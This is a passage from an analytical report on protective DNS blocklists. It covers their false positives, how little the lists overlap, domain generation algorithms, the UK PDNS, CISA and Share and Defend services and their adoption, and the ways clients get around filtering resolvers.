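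Registries could also shorten the first stage by publishing their changes sooner. Verisign once offered a feed of changes to .com every five minutes, but ended it over concerns that spammers were abusing the data. Sommese and colleagues want registries to bring such feeds back for approved users. Suppliers would then find names sooner, but would still have to judge which ones are malicious.

### Innocent names and shared names

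A wrongly listed domain stops working for every client of every resolver that uses the list. In *Indicator of Benignity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes that customers reported to Palo Alto Networks from 2019 to 2024. The company received 123,491 reports and confirmed 121,073 (98%) of them. That is about 55 confirmed mistakes a day, compared with the 1.6 million new malicious domains the company detects daily.

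The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because a customer has to notice the block, suspect the filter and report it. For an obscure domain, few people may ever be able to do so. Infoblox saw 95 per cent of threat-related domains at only one customer, and if an innocent domain on the list has equally few visitors, it could stay there for a long time. Fear of false positives is one of the main reasons companies don't use such detection systems, according to Liu, Sun and colleagues.

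Some listings are harder to judge. In Quad9's *Trends H1 2026* (2026), a report from the non-profit public resolver, the 50 most-blocked domains include four pools for jointly mining the cryptocurrency Monero. Quad9 acknowledges that mining pools are legitimate services, but says that most traffic on this scale comes from malware that mines on other people's computers. The top 50 also include a public service that estimates the location of an IP address, which malware uses to profile its victims, and two domains of a popular child-tracking app that several suppliers class as stalkerware. Blocking these domains also affects people who use the services as intended.

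A similar problem arises when a criminal breaks into somebody else's website. If the florist's site contains a criminal's phishing page, a rule against florist.example blocks the shop as well. Mashood and Nabeel classed about 89 per cent of 1.52 million malicious domains from January to May 2026 as created by attackers, which leaves some 160,000 compromised ones. In Lim and colleagues' phishing data, about a third of the domains were classed as compromised. However, those compromised domains had a median age of only 86 days when they reached a blocklist, which seems young for established websites, so some of them may have belonged to attackers.

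With shared platforms, the difficulty lies in what the DNS can see. Suppose the phisher uses a free website builder instead of buying a domain. Some builders give each customer a separate name, such as parcel-refund.sitebuilder.example. The resolver can block that name and leave the other customers alone. Other platforms put every customer under one name and tell them apart by what follows it:

- sitebuilder.example/parcel-refund
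- sitebuilder.example/village-choir

For both pages, the phone sends the resolver only the name sitebuilder.example. It later sends the rest of the link to the web server over a separate connection, so the resolver cannot block the phishing page without blocking the choir and every other customer. A more precise blocklist entry isn't possible, because both pages share that domain name. An RPZ rule on the server's address would have the same effect, since both pages come from the same server.

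A browser has the full URL, so a list such as Google Safe Browsing can include a single page. The platform can also delete the page, which *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) describes as the most efficient way to protect users. The resolver's operator has to leave a large platform unblocked and rely on one of these other defences.

### Three free lists and one week of queries

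*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, by David Plonka, Branden Palacio and Debbie Perouli, examines how much of an ordinary network's traffic a blocklist would stop. The researchers studied a network in Wisconsin that serves hundreds of schools, universities and other members. They recorded the resolvers' answers from 19 to 25 June 2025, without blocking anything, and checked which names appeared on three free blocklists. The lists came from the commercial Open Threat Exchange (OTX), a curator known as HaGeZi and the University of Toulouse. The researchers chose lists that claim to cover only threats, not advertising or adult content.

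The recording contained over 890 million packets with answers, for 1.79 million different names.

| List | Names on the list | Names that users asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OTX phishing and scam list | 180,521 | 27 |
| HaGeZi threat intelligence feed | 496,328 | 2,907 |
| Toulouse malware list | 195,933 | 236 |

Allowing for overlaps, the three lists together would have blocked 3,140 names, about one in 570. The researchers counted names, so this doesn't show what share of queries a filter would have stopped. A live service would probably have blocked more, because the copies of the lists dated from 13 or 15 June and lacked domains that the curators discovered during the week of the recording, and many phishing sites last less than a week.

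The lists had little in common. The HaGeZi and Toulouse lists shared 55,451 names, about 28 per cent of the Toulouse list, but OTX shared only about 1 per cent of its names with either of the others. All three lists shared 665 names. The lists overlapped even less among the names that users asked for. HaGeZi and Toulouse shared 27 of these, HaGeZi and OTX shared three, and Toulouse and OTX shared none.

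Some of this is expected because a phishing list and a malware list cover different things. But the curators present all three as protection against threats, and an employer would get very different protection depending on which one it picked. Quad9 combines many commercial and non-commercial sources to cover more, though using several lists also brings in the mistakes of each.

The lack of agreement also makes filters hard to compare. Quad9 reran an outside test after a correction to how responses were recorded, and it blocked 42.0 per cent of 500 malware names, 62.0 per cent of 500 names linked to exploits and only 8.8 per cent of 500 phishing names. Quad9 scored high in another test, and explained that one of its suppliers was apparently importing the list the testers had used. Such a test largely measures how much two lists overlap. To learn how many malicious domains a filter misses,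 testers would have to find malicious domains independently of both lists.

The Wisconsin researchers are most concerned about provenance, meaning the ability to find out why a name is on a list. An administrator who gets a complaint about a blocked domain often can't see the evidence, who judged it or what kind of threat they thought the domain posed. The researchers found no common set of categories and no organised oversight, and they say commercial products have the same gaps. They expect automated decisions to make this worse, because the lists will change more often and for reasons that are harder to reconstruct.

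APNIC's *DNS blocking in practice* (2026) suggests that research and education networks, whose members have similar needs, develop their own blocking policies together. It adds that a good list for a family's home network may be a poor choice for a university with thousands of students. A shared policy seems sensible, though it would give each network a lot of work, and a locally curated list could still be slow to include a new domain.

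Even a perfect list of domain names would miss malware that connects directly to an IP address. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity* (2026) counts 31,139 domain names and 592,094 IPv4 addresses that people reported for serving or distributing malware from April to June 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because most of that quarter's malware records concern traffic injection and attack tools, whose addresses a victim doesn't necessarily contact.

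### Names that malware computes

If malware always contacts the same command-and-control domain, defenders need to list only one name. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) avoids this by computing new names from something that every infected machine knows, often the date. A toy DGA could number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25 and start with the day of the month. It would get each further letter by multiplying the last number by 7, adding 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 26.

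On the 7th this gives 7, 0, 3, 24, 15, 4, so every infected machine looks up hadype.example. On the 8th they look up ihadyp.example. The criminal runs the same calculation and registers the name in time. Real algorithms use larger numbers and can produce thousands of names a day. The malware tries one after another until a name resolves to the command-and-control server, so the criminal only has to register a few.

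*Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020) explains why this favours the criminal. To take control of the botnet by registering its domain names first, defenders would have to buy all of them, typically thousands to disrupt it for a single day, while the criminal needs only one that works.

Blocking the domains that malware generates costs less than buying them. Analysts who obtain a copy of the malware can extract the algorithm that produces the names, run it with next month's dates and add the results to a blocklist before anyone registers them, which removes the detection delay entirely. However, they have to take the code apart and know the algorithm's starting value in advance, and a short generated name such as hadype.example may already belong to somebody innocent.

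Defenders without the algorithm can look for its effects. An infected machine asks for many names that don't exist, so it receives an unusual number of "no such name" replies. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) describes a system called Pleiades, which relies on criminals registering only some of the computed names. Other detectors look for names that seem random, but the survey lists low accuracy among their problems.

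Blocking most computed names has no effect. If the malware tries 1,000 names and the criminal has registered one, the other 999 would have returned "no such name" without any filter. The defender lists them all because only the criminal knows which one will work. A list with millions of computed names can therefore look far more comprehensive than it is, since very few of those names may ever resolve.

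A resolver's statistics can't show how many listed names criminals actually register, because a filter can refuse a name without checking whether it exists. But Quad9's figures for January to June 2026 give a strong hint. It blocked 195 million different names under .su, the Soviet Union's old domain ending, and received 576 million queries for them, or about three per name, compared with 148 million names and 33.9 billion queries under .com, or about 229 per name.

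Quad9 sees the .su pattern as a sign of DGAs and describes .su as a factory for disposable domains. But Lim and colleagues give a dollar as the price of some of the cheapest domains, and even at that price, registering 195 million names would cost 195 million dollars. Probably either most of the names were never registered, or many of them were subdomains of a much smaller number of registered domains.

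### Fourteen billion blocked queries

The 50 domains that Quad9 blocked most often in the first half of 2026 received over 14 billion queries, including more than 1.1 billion for the most-blocked domain. Quad9 suspects that the queries for that domain came from cheap Android TV boxes sold with malware already installed, partly because the traffic resembles that of known TV-box botnets and two other domains in the top 50 belong to confirmed TV-box malware.

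The domain is one of six with similar, apparently computed names. Queries for this group fell from over 930 million in January to under 25 million in June. Over the same months, the two confirmed domains went from no visible traffic to a combined 98 million queries a month. Quad9 takes this as evidence that the operators were retiring old names and moving to new ones. Six names in six months is far fewer than thousands a day, so the malware may use a short list. Some of the names remained in use for months, which leaves far more time to add them to a blocklist than there is with a phishing page.

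The fall of more than 97 per cent could equally mean that blocking succeeded, that people unplugged their boxes, or that the malware switched to names that Quad9 hadn't listed. A count of blocked queries can't show whether the malware switched names, because Quad9 answers queries for unlisted names as normal and they aren't counted.

Quad9 points out that the totals also don't measure the number of infected devices. A box that can't reach its server may keep trying, so 1.1 billion queries in six months could come from about 700 boxes if each queried the domain every ten seconds, or about 250,000 if each did so once an hour. Caching complicates this further, since a device or home router that has cached the blocked response doesn't have to query again.

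The largest group in the top 50 may involve few victims. It consists of 13 domains that imitate CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and it received more than 4.6 billion queries. Eleven of the domains received roughly 400 million each, which Quad9 considers too uniform for ordinary victims, and it suspects automated systems. Quad9 could not identify who or what was responsible for the second most-queried domain in the top 50, which received over a billion queries, and asked other researchers for help.

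One domain can also distort a comparison between periods. In Quad9's *Trends H2 2025*, a single domain of the Mirai botnet, which infects cameras and home routers, accounted for more than 1.8 billion queries in one month. By the first half of 2026, the domain had dropped out of the top 50.

Harm prevented is even harder to count, because a blocked query would not necessarily have led to harm. The query may be for a domain that was already dead or had never existed, or come from a security scanner that was in no danger. Even a person who taps the link to parcel-refund.example may recognise the fake page and close it. In Oest and colleagues' data, at least 7.42 per cent of visitors to the phishing pages went on to suffer fraud. DNSFilter says that it blocks about 200 million queries a day and that these represent phishing campaigns that never reached their targets and malware that never spread.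 Some of them surely do, but to estimate the harm prevented, a filter's operator would need to know how many different people it stopped from reaching a live page, and how many of them would have been deceived.

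## Who runs filtering resolvers, and how many users they reach

Few people choose their recursive resolver, because a phone or laptop uses whichever one the network gives it. A filtering service's reach therefore depends heavily on whether people have to switch to it themselves, an employer imposes it, or a provider turns it on for every customer.

### Resolvers that people choose

Anyone can use Quad9 for free by entering its address, 9.9.9.9, in the settings of a device or home router. It combines lists of malicious domains from more than 25 threat-intelligence providers. Quad9 has over 230 clusters of resolvers in more than 110 countries and reports an average of more than 670 million blocks a day. It doesn't give its number of users or total queries alongside that figure, so outsiders can't work out what share of queries it blocks.

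Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, offers filtering, but users have to know which resolver address to pick. Its main resolver, 1.1.1.1, doesn't filter, while 1.1.1.2 blocks malware and 1.1.1.3 blocks malware and adult content. Some governments also back a public resolver. Canada supports Canadian Shield, a free service from CIRA, the registry for .ca. The European Commission announced DNS4EU in January 2022 and chose a public-private consortium to run it and sign up 100 million users.

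*Two Sides of the Shield* (Rodríguez, Anghel and colleagues, 2023) measured how many people use filtering resolvers. Its data came from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, which runs online advertisements with a script that makes each viewer's device look up a unique name. No resolver can have that name in its cache, so the query always reaches APNIC's authoritative server, and the server's log shows which resolver sent it.

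For each name, the researchers used the first resolver that queried it. Their data ran from January to June 2022, with about 15 million queries a day. They classed a public resolver as protective if its operator advertised protection against threats such as malware and phishing. Quad9, Cloudflare and the Russian company Yandex each run filtered and unfiltered versions, which the researchers couldn't tell apart in the data, so they classed these as possibly protective.

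| Region | User's own network, usually the provider | Protective public resolver | Possibly protective | Unfiltered public resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 58.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Americas | 65.0% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 20.2% |
| Asia | 59.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| Europe | 75.2% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| Oceania | 83.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 7.0% |

Weighted by the number of queries, the share is about 1.0 per cent for protective resolvers and 2.3 per cent for possibly protective ones. These figures exclude China, where the sample was too small relative to the number of users.

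Protective resolvers received the largest shares of queries in Israel (34 per cent), Afghanistan (25), Cyprus (23) and Montenegro (22). Tanzania came next with 9. The data don't show who set up the resolvers, but it is unlikely that a third of Israelis changed their settings by hand. A single large provider would produce the same figure by forwarding its customers' queries to a service such as Cisco's OpenDNS.

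*Centrality in the DNS* (Huston, 2026) gives newer figures from APNIC. They aren't directly comparable with those of Rodríguez and colleagues, because Huston counts every resolver that sees a query, and about 60 per cent of the time a device's query goes to two or more.

| Resolver | Share of users, 2022 | Share of users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User's own network, usually the provider | 65.0% | 65.0% |
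| All public resolvers | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Google Public DNS (unfiltered) | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Cloudflare (filtered and unfiltered) | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OneDNS, DNSPAI and 114DNS (China) | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Quad9 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| OpenDNS | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| DNS4EU | none | 0.1% |

Rodríguez and colleagues class the three Chinese services and OpenDNS as protective. Together with Quad9, these services grew from 2.1 per cent of users to 4.3 per cent, and the Chinese services account for more than half of that use. These figures may overstate the protection, because Huston counts a device for Quad9 even if it also queries an unfiltered resolver, which may still give it the phisher's address.

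DNS4EU is far from its goal of 100 million users. If there are about six billion internet users, its 0.1 per cent share is about six million people, not counting any it reaches through internet providers' own resolvers. On the same assumption, Quad9's share would be about 54 million people. Quad9 has since had to give up its users in France, for reasons covered later.

Accounts of the trend differ. Badiei, in *Why DNS Resolvers Are the Next Internet Frontline*, also using APNIC's data, writes that the use of public resolvers has halved since 2022. The choice of starting point may explain the difference. Huston (2022), in a May 2022 presentation, *The DNS Resolver Landscape*, put Google's share at 25 per cent, but his 2026 table gives 14 per cent for 2022. He had last examined the subject in November 2022. If the table uses figures from then, Google's share fell sharply during that year and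 has been stable since. A change in how APNIC counts could also explain the gap.

Huston also observes that business networks use public resolvers far more than home networks do. Many of Quad9's users may therefore be employees whose network administrator chose the resolver for them.

### Services for public bodies

Britain's protective DNS service, PDNS, is free to its users. According to the NCSC, the Cabinet Office requires central government departments to use it, and other eligible organisations may join. The NCSC (2022) reported that the number of organisations using it rose from 928 to 1,140 in 2022. Schools have their own version, which they can get through a local authority, an academy trust or the NCSC. According to the security magazine HSToday, it covered more than 13,000 schools by the time of the NCSC's 2025 review.

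Nominet, the registry for .uk, ran PDNS until the consulting company Accenture and Cloudflare took over. Accenture's *The National Cyber Security Centre boosts public sector safety* reports over 8 million users in more than 1,000 organisations. In the first month under the new operators, PDNS analysed 100 billion queries and blocked 350 million threats, or 0.35 per cent. It blocked 2 billion in the first six months, about 333 million a month, so the monthly number seems to have stayed fairly steady.

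The United States has a similar service for federal civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it with Cloudflare's help and combines commercial blocklists with those of the government and individual agencies. The law requires the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to provide this kind of protection. Once an agency signs up, its staff are covered without having to do anything.

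CISA's protective DNS resolver served 104 agencies and handled 1.6 billion queries a day in July 2024, according to its *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Fact Sheet* (2024). An undated GovCIO Media & Research article, *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks*, reports more than 110 agencies and over 3 billion queries a day. CISA has also tested the service with hospitals, water utilities and power generators.

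The same article quotes the service's product manager as saying that it has made over 700 billion blocks, which is almost certainly a slip. The article's headline gives a little over 1 billion, and at 3 billion queries a day, the service would have to block every query for nearly eight months to reach 700 billion.

CISA stopped 2.62 billion malicious connections on federal civilian networks and 371 million in critical infrastructure in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. CISA may have stopped some of these by means other than DNS, so these totals are only an upper limit on the number its resolver blocked.

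| Service and period | Queries | Blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK PDNS under Nominet, average month, September 2019 to August 2020 (sample) | 13 billion | 5 million | 0.04% |
| UK PDNS under Accenture and Cloudflare, first month | 100 billion | 350 million | 0.35% |
| CISA, 2025, assuming 3 billion queries a day | 1.1 trillion | At most 2.62 billion | At most 0.24% |

The British share is about nine times what it was in the older sample, but the increase can't be read as a difference in protection because the lists, the organisations and possibly the way of counting have changed. One infected machine can also generate a huge number of blocked queries. In the older sample, one query in 2,600 was blocked overall, but only one in 62,000 at the median organisation, so a small number of organisations must have accounted for most of the blocks.

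Rodríguez and colleagues report that Australia encourages public bodies that provide critical services to use a government resolver called AUPDNS. Singapore launched a national protective DNS service in October 2026, according to *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* (Chee, 2026).

### What the British service may save

While Nominet was still running PDNS, it paid the Cyentia Institute, a security research company, to estimate how much money the service saved. Nominet's *Quantifying the financial savings Protective DNS (PDNS) brings to the UK* reports savings of at least 59 million pounds in a typical year. The British government neither produced nor endorsed the estimate.

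Cyentia worked with data from 267 public bodies and modelled three types of loss:

- **Ordinary infections.** Malware usually contacts its command-and-control domain only after it has got past an organisation's other defences. Cyentia therefore treated each malware family that made such contact as an incident. It arrived at 4,005 a year and assumed that each would have cost between half an hour and two hours of staff time.
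- **Ransomware.** Some of the families were known to encrypt files or extort money. Cyentia estimated about 1,400 such incidents a year, most likely costing 36,500 pounds each, with a range of 15,000 to 55,000.
- **Major breaches.** Data that mainly covered the United States gave a public body a 5.4 per cent chance per year of a breach serious enough to become public. Cyentia assumed that DNS controls could prevent about a third of these.

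The one-third figure comes from *Measuring the Economic Value of DNS*, a 2019 study for the Global Cyber Alliance. It found that DNS played a part in about a third of the incidents in a large collection of breach data from Verizon. But a filter could have prevented those incidents only if it had already listed the domains, and the last section showed how often lists add domains late.

Cyentia then simulated 10,000 years. Savings exceeded 59 million pounds in half of them and were between 48 million and 223 million pounds in nine out of ten.

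Cyentia considered the weaknesses in its estimates for smaller incidents fairly unimportant because major breaches accounted for most of the money. Major breaches may dominate in the worst years, but they don't seem to in a typical one. If 1,400 ransomware incidents cost 36,500 pounds each, they account for about 51 million of the 59 million pounds, so the headline figure depends mainly on whether those incidents would have happened.

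That is more than five ransomware incidents a year for every organisation in the sample, which is hard to believe. Some of the blocked malware would presumably have failed anyway, because antivirus software would have removed it or the criminals would not have followed up. Cyentia also based its rates on about four months of data from 2020, when many people had just started working from home. It did not adjust for harmless domains that PDNS had blocked by mistake.

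Other choices made the estimate too low. Cyentia left out lost productivity and disruption to public services, and it counted malware families instead of infected machines because caching hides how many machines each query represents. The 59 million pounds is a rough guess from a study the operator paid for, so it is weak evidence. Accenture nevertheless says "the new PDNS system" prevents losses of at least 59 million pounds a year, the same amount Cyentia calculated for the old one.

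### Filtering by default

For the general public, the NCSC instead runs Share and Defend, a programme that gives internet providers a list of malicious domains to block. When the NCSC announced it in May 2024, The Record's *New UK system will see ISPs benefit from same protections* reported that providers could add the domains to their own DNS platforms. So this is resolver blocking, even though later reports refer to blocked "clicks". Providers choose whether to join, and customers of those that do are protected automatically.

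The list draws on feeds that only the NCSC has, commercial feeds, the Cyber Defence Alliance (a group of financial companies), websites the public has reported, and data from PDNS. Each provider decides which of the listed sites to block.

According to Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites* (2026), the NCSC said in April 2026 that the programme protected 46 million mobile users and 12 million fixed-line subscribers. The alerts go to BT, BT's mobile company EE, and VodafoneThree. The wholesale broadband company PXC and Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, also take part.

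The sum of these two figures, 58 million, isn't the number of people covered, because many people have both a mobile phone and a broadband connection, while one broadband connection usually serves a whole household. The totals probably also include customers who have switched to another resolver. Protection may also differ between customers, because their providers block different sites.

The billion blocked clicks cover only BT and EE. In December 2025, BT (2025) had reported almost a billion for the programme in less than a year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* also attributes that figure to the whole service. The figures are too round to show whether the pace of blocking has changed.

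In August 2026 the New Zealand provider 2degrees began blocking known malicious sites for all customers who use its DNS servers, using a feed from the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Tarre (2026), in *2degrees turns on default blocks for malicious sites*, reports that customers don't have to sign up, install anything or change a setting.

Although it is unclear how best to count users, Share and Defend's 46 million mobile users in one country are close to the rough estimate of 54 million for Quad9 worldwide. Share and Defend reached its users through agreements with only a few companies, while Quad9 had to win over one person or network at a time.

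### Why an offer reaches so few people

People seem to like the idea of protective DNS. In August 2022, Rodríguez and colleagues described such a service to 295 people they had recruited from 29 countries through the survey site Prolific. Fifty-two said they were extremely likely to use it and 120 said they were somewhat likely, together 58 per cent of the sample.

The survey also recorded which resolver some participants were using. Eleven participants said they already used a public filtering resolver. Of the eight whose resolver was recorded, seven were using their internet provider's, and the eighth had named OpenDNS but was using Yandex. Some may have answered on a phone or away from home, where their usual settings didn't apply. Of the nineteen participants who were using a protective or possibly protective resolver, eighteen had never heard of such a service or didn't think they used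 one.

Between February and August 2021, a Dutch internet provider invited customers with malware infections to turn on a free filtering service. Signing up on the provider's website took about two minutes. Of the 284 customers invited, 25 (9 per cent) accepted, even though their infections gave them more reason than most to want protection.

The two results come from different people in different years, so the gap between 58 and 9 per cent doesn't reliably measure how often people fail to act on their intentions. The survey also explained the service at some length, while the provider sent an invitation but no reminder.

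Rodríguez and colleagues later interviewed 24 of the Dutch customers, 15 of whom hadn't turned on the service. Four of the 15 thought their antivirus software was enough. Three had tried to turn it on and failed, and two didn't understand how it worked. Others had forgotten, feared they would be billed later or worried that the filter would block something they needed. Only one said he preferred to manage his own security. Most of these obstacles disappear if the provider turns on the service for customers, because they don't have to follow instructions or remember to do it.

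In the survey, 53 per cent of participants wanted their internet provider to run a default service, 34 per cent a commercial company and only 8 per cent the government. When asked whom they would reject, 65 per cent named the government, mostly out of distrust or concern for their privacy. Share and Defend fits these preferences fairly well because the provider runs the resolver, so people's queries don't have to go to a government service. But people still have to trust the government's list, which comes partly from secret sources.

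Two of the 12 companies and public bodies in the study said they already filtered on their own resolvers. They would rather get a blocklist from the government than use its service, partly because they could then remove entries they disagreed with.

The main obstacle to filtering by default is that providers have little reason to pay for it. DNS experts told Rodríguez and colleagues that filtering costs money to maintain and brings in no revenue. A provider that sends its customers to someone else's protective resolver also can no longer see the queries that show which customers have infected devices. A shared blocklist lets providers filter on their own resolvers, so they can still see those queries and spend less on maintenance. The researchers recommended sharing lists and suggested that governments subsidise providers' DNS software and staff.

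Turning the filter on by default has disadvantages. Of the 24 Dutch customers, 16 were concerned about privacy or the use of their data, and nobody asks customers before turning on a default filter. Customers who don't know the filter exists are also unlikely to report its mistakes, and the researchers warn that people who resent it may take greater risks to get around it. These seem to be good reasons to give clear notice and an easy way to opt out, but not to leave the filter off until people ask for it. The Dutch result suggests that most people would never get the filter if they had to ask, including those who wouldn't have minded it.

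### Who is covered, and who isn't

Office workers in the public sector are probably the best protected group. British civil servants and US federal employees get a filtering resolver at work, and CISA's service can also cover laptops and phones outside the office. Private companies vary more. Of the 12 organisations interviewed, two used an outside protective service, two filtered on their own resolvers, and one had dropped its service because of the cost.

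Whether home users are protected depends mostly on their country and provider. BT customers in Britain and 2degrees customers in New Zealand are protected automatically. In Canada and the European Union, the government-backed public resolvers protect only people who switch to them or whose provider or employer switches them. The total number of people with some protection is unknown, because APNIC measures which resolver people use but not whether an internet provider's resolver filters. The 65 per cent who use their own network's resolver include both BT's customers and people with no protection.

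A provider's filter also stops protecting a phone once the phone leaves the provider's network. A manager at an internet provider told Rodríguez and colleagues he worried that customers infected elsewhere might blame the service. Cheap connected devices, such as heating controllers, benefit most from filtering that is on by default, because nobody can install antivirus software on them and their owners are unlikely to change their DNS settings.

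Filtering by default at internet providers has little effect in countries where most people don't use their provider's resolver. In Zambia, only 3 per cent of queries in 2022 went to a resolver on the user's own network, while 72 per cent went to unfiltered public resolvers. Huston finds that Google's resolver still dominates in parts of central and eastern Africa and in Afghanistan, so Google's default matters more there than the providers' defaults. Google's resolver serves 14.6 per cent of the world's users, and turning on a filter there could protect more people than all the public protective resolvers in Huston's table do now. Google would then also decide which names to block for all of those users.

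## How a client avoids a filtering resolver

How easily a client avoids a filtering resolver depends on who decides where its queries go, and whether that person wants the block.

Someone who taps a link to parcel-refund.example doesn't want to reach a phishing page, and will rarely change the phone's settings if the page fails to load. The phisher wants the page to load but doesn't control the phone. A link to a numeric address such as 192.0.2.44 would bypass the resolver, but it would look nothing like a parcel company's link.

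The owner of an infected laptop would want the block but doesn't know that malware is making queries. The malware's author chose how it finds its server. The simplest malware looks up a name through the operating system, so it uses the laptop's usual resolver. Other malware has its own way of finding the server, which the owner is unlikely to notice.

Anyone who controls a machine can choose its resolver, whether they are a criminal with a rented server or somebody at home who wants to visit a site that their internet provider blocks. When Turkey blocked Twitter in 2014, people painted the address of Google's resolver, 8.8.8.8, on walls, according to the Internet Society's *Blocage DNS imposé* (2025). Aaron observes that DNS blocking may mainly affect less technical users who don't know how to get around it. That is a serious weakness in a ban on Twitter but a much smaller one in a phishing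 filter, because those users are among the people the filter is meant to protect.

### Using a different resolver

The easiest way to avoid a filter is to change the device's settings so that it queries another public resolver. This is free and takes a minute or two. The user loses the filter's protection and, on an office network, access to internal names that only the employer's resolver can look up.

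Malware can change the settings too. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes a known class of malware that points a device at another resolver, usually a malicious one. That resolver can then send the user to fake sites or pages full of advertising. The filter no longer covers the malware or any other program that relies on the device's settings.

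A client can also run its own recursive resolver, which starts at the root servers and follows the referrals. The Internet Society calls this uncommon and impractical for most people. Somebody has to install and maintain the software, and lookups are often slower because the client can't use answers that a busy resolver has cached for others.

These methods defeat only the filtering resolver. They don't help if the registrar or registry suspends the domain.

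Organisations sometimes bypass their own filter by accident. CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024), written for US federal agencies, describes two ways this happens. Many DNS servers hold a list of the root servers, and under certain conditions they use it to do lookups themselves instead of forwarding them to the protective resolver. Administrators may also enter an unfiltered public resolver as a backup, which the server may use even when the protective resolver is working, because DNS servers commonly don't strictly follow the order of priority. CISA tells agencies to switch off the root list and set up alerts for when a backup is in use.

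### Encrypted DNS

Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, so the local network can read, block or redirect them. Encrypted DNS prevents this by sending queries to the resolver over an encrypted connection. Each of its three main forms uses a port, a number that identifies the service the traffic is for. DNS over TLS (DoT) and DNS over QUIC (DoQ) use port 853, which makes them easy to recognise. DNS over HTTPS (DoH) uses port 443, the same as ordinary websites, so it blends in with web traffic.

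Encrypting DNS queries doesn't by itself get around a filtering resolver. CISA's protective resolver accepts encrypted queries and filters them like any others. The filter fails only if a program sends its queries to a different resolver, and the major browsers differ in whether they do this.

- **Chrome** switches to DoH if the resolver the device already uses supports it. CISA's *Addressing DNS Resolution on Federal Networks Memo* describes Google's approach as upgrading the protocol and not the provider, so a filter that the device uses stays in place.
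- **Firefox** has its own list of DoH providers. According to CISA's 2024 guidance, recent versions use an outside provider automatically, and so bypass the network's filter unless somebody configures them differently.
- **Safari** leaves lookups to the operating system.

A Firefox user may therefore lose a phishing filter without choosing to. For phishing, this accidental loss matters more than deliberate avoidance, because the victim would have wanted the block. A user whose connection had no filter loses no protection. According to Security Magazine, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says outside DoH resolvers can be good for home and mobile users and for networks without DNS security controls. The NSA advises companies to allow only their designated resolver.

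DoH appeals to malware developers because the network operator sees an ordinary encrypted web connection and can't read the name being looked up. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) cites an implant called ChamelDoH as an example. The developer needs little beyond some extra code and a DoH resolver that stays reachable. Like any other change of resolver, DoH doesn't help if the registry has removed the name.

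It is hard to measure how often malware uses DoH because the encryption hides the names being looked up. Hynek (2021) reports measurements by a large European internet provider, a European university and a global security company. All three found at least a thousand times more ordinary DNS traffic than encrypted DNS traffic. The figures are five years old and cover all uses, so they are little evidence of how often malware uses DoH. They do suggest that in 2021 a network that filtered only ordinary DNS still covered the great majority of lookups.

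### VPNs and Tor

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a device's traffic and sends it through a remote server. That server's network normally handles the DNS lookups too, so the local resolver receives no queries. Tor works similarly but passes the traffic through several relays, which makes it harder to trace. The Internet Society says both tools are increasingly common and even non-technical people can use them.

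A VPN slows the connection and often requires a subscription, and the user has to trust its operator, who can see which servers the device contacts. The VPN gets past every filter on the local network, including those that inspect web traffic, but it can't restore a suspended domain. People who install a VPN to watch foreign television may also lose their provider's phishing filter without realising it, unless the VPN has a filter of its own.

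Some networks and governments block Tor. Aaron describes blocking VPNs as a cat-and-mouse game, because VPN operators can move to new addresses when a network blocks the old ones.

### Contact without a domain name

Malware with an IP address in its code doesn't need the DNS. NSA and CISA's *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021) calls this an inherent constraint of protective DNS and tells customers not to rely on such a service alone. Malware of this kind also isn't stopped when a registrar or registry suspends a domain.

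However, a fixed address is harder to replace than a domain's address. If the hosting company shuts down the server at 192.0.2.44, malware that contains only that address can no longer reach its operator. With a domain, the operator could have pointed the name at a new server within minutes. The operator can include several addresses, but anyone who analyzes the malware can read them all and pass them to networks and hosting companies.

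The method has been very common in malware for connected devices such as cameras and routers. *Analyzing Endpoints in the Internet of Things Malware* (2019) reports that 2,318 of 2,423 malware samples, or 95.66 per cent, contained IP addresses of attack sources or command-and-control servers. The samples contained only 877 different addresses, which means that many of them shared the same ones.

This doesn't mean that 96 per cent of such malware avoided the DNS, because the researchers read the code and didn't observe traffic, and a sample can contain both addresses and domain names. The samples are also old, and malware for laptops and phones may behave differently. *Understanding Internet of Things Malware by Analyzing Endpoints in their Static Artifacts* (2021) gives the same percentage, but probably for the same samples, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, a resolver block looks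 like poor protection for cameras if even half of the malware that targets them can use a fixed address.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines keep lists of one another's addresses and pass commands along, so there is no central server to block or domain to suspend. Such a botnet is harder to write and maintain than malware that contacts one server. A newly infected machine needs a few working addresses to join, and many home routers refuse incoming connections, so only some machines can act as hubs. Researchers can also join the network and collect the addresses of infected machines.

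### Names on a blockchain and messages on platforms

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers copy, and some blockchains can store records linking names to addresses. No registrar or registry can remove these records. But ordinary resolvers don't recognise the names, so malware needs either software that can read the ledger or a gateway, which is a website that reads the ledger for it.

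The gateway is the weak point because it usually has an ordinary domain name, which a resolver can block. If the malware instead contacts the blockchain's computers by IP address, no name-based block works. The operator may have to pay a fee for each change to the record. Because the ledger is public, defenders can read the new address as soon as the malware can.

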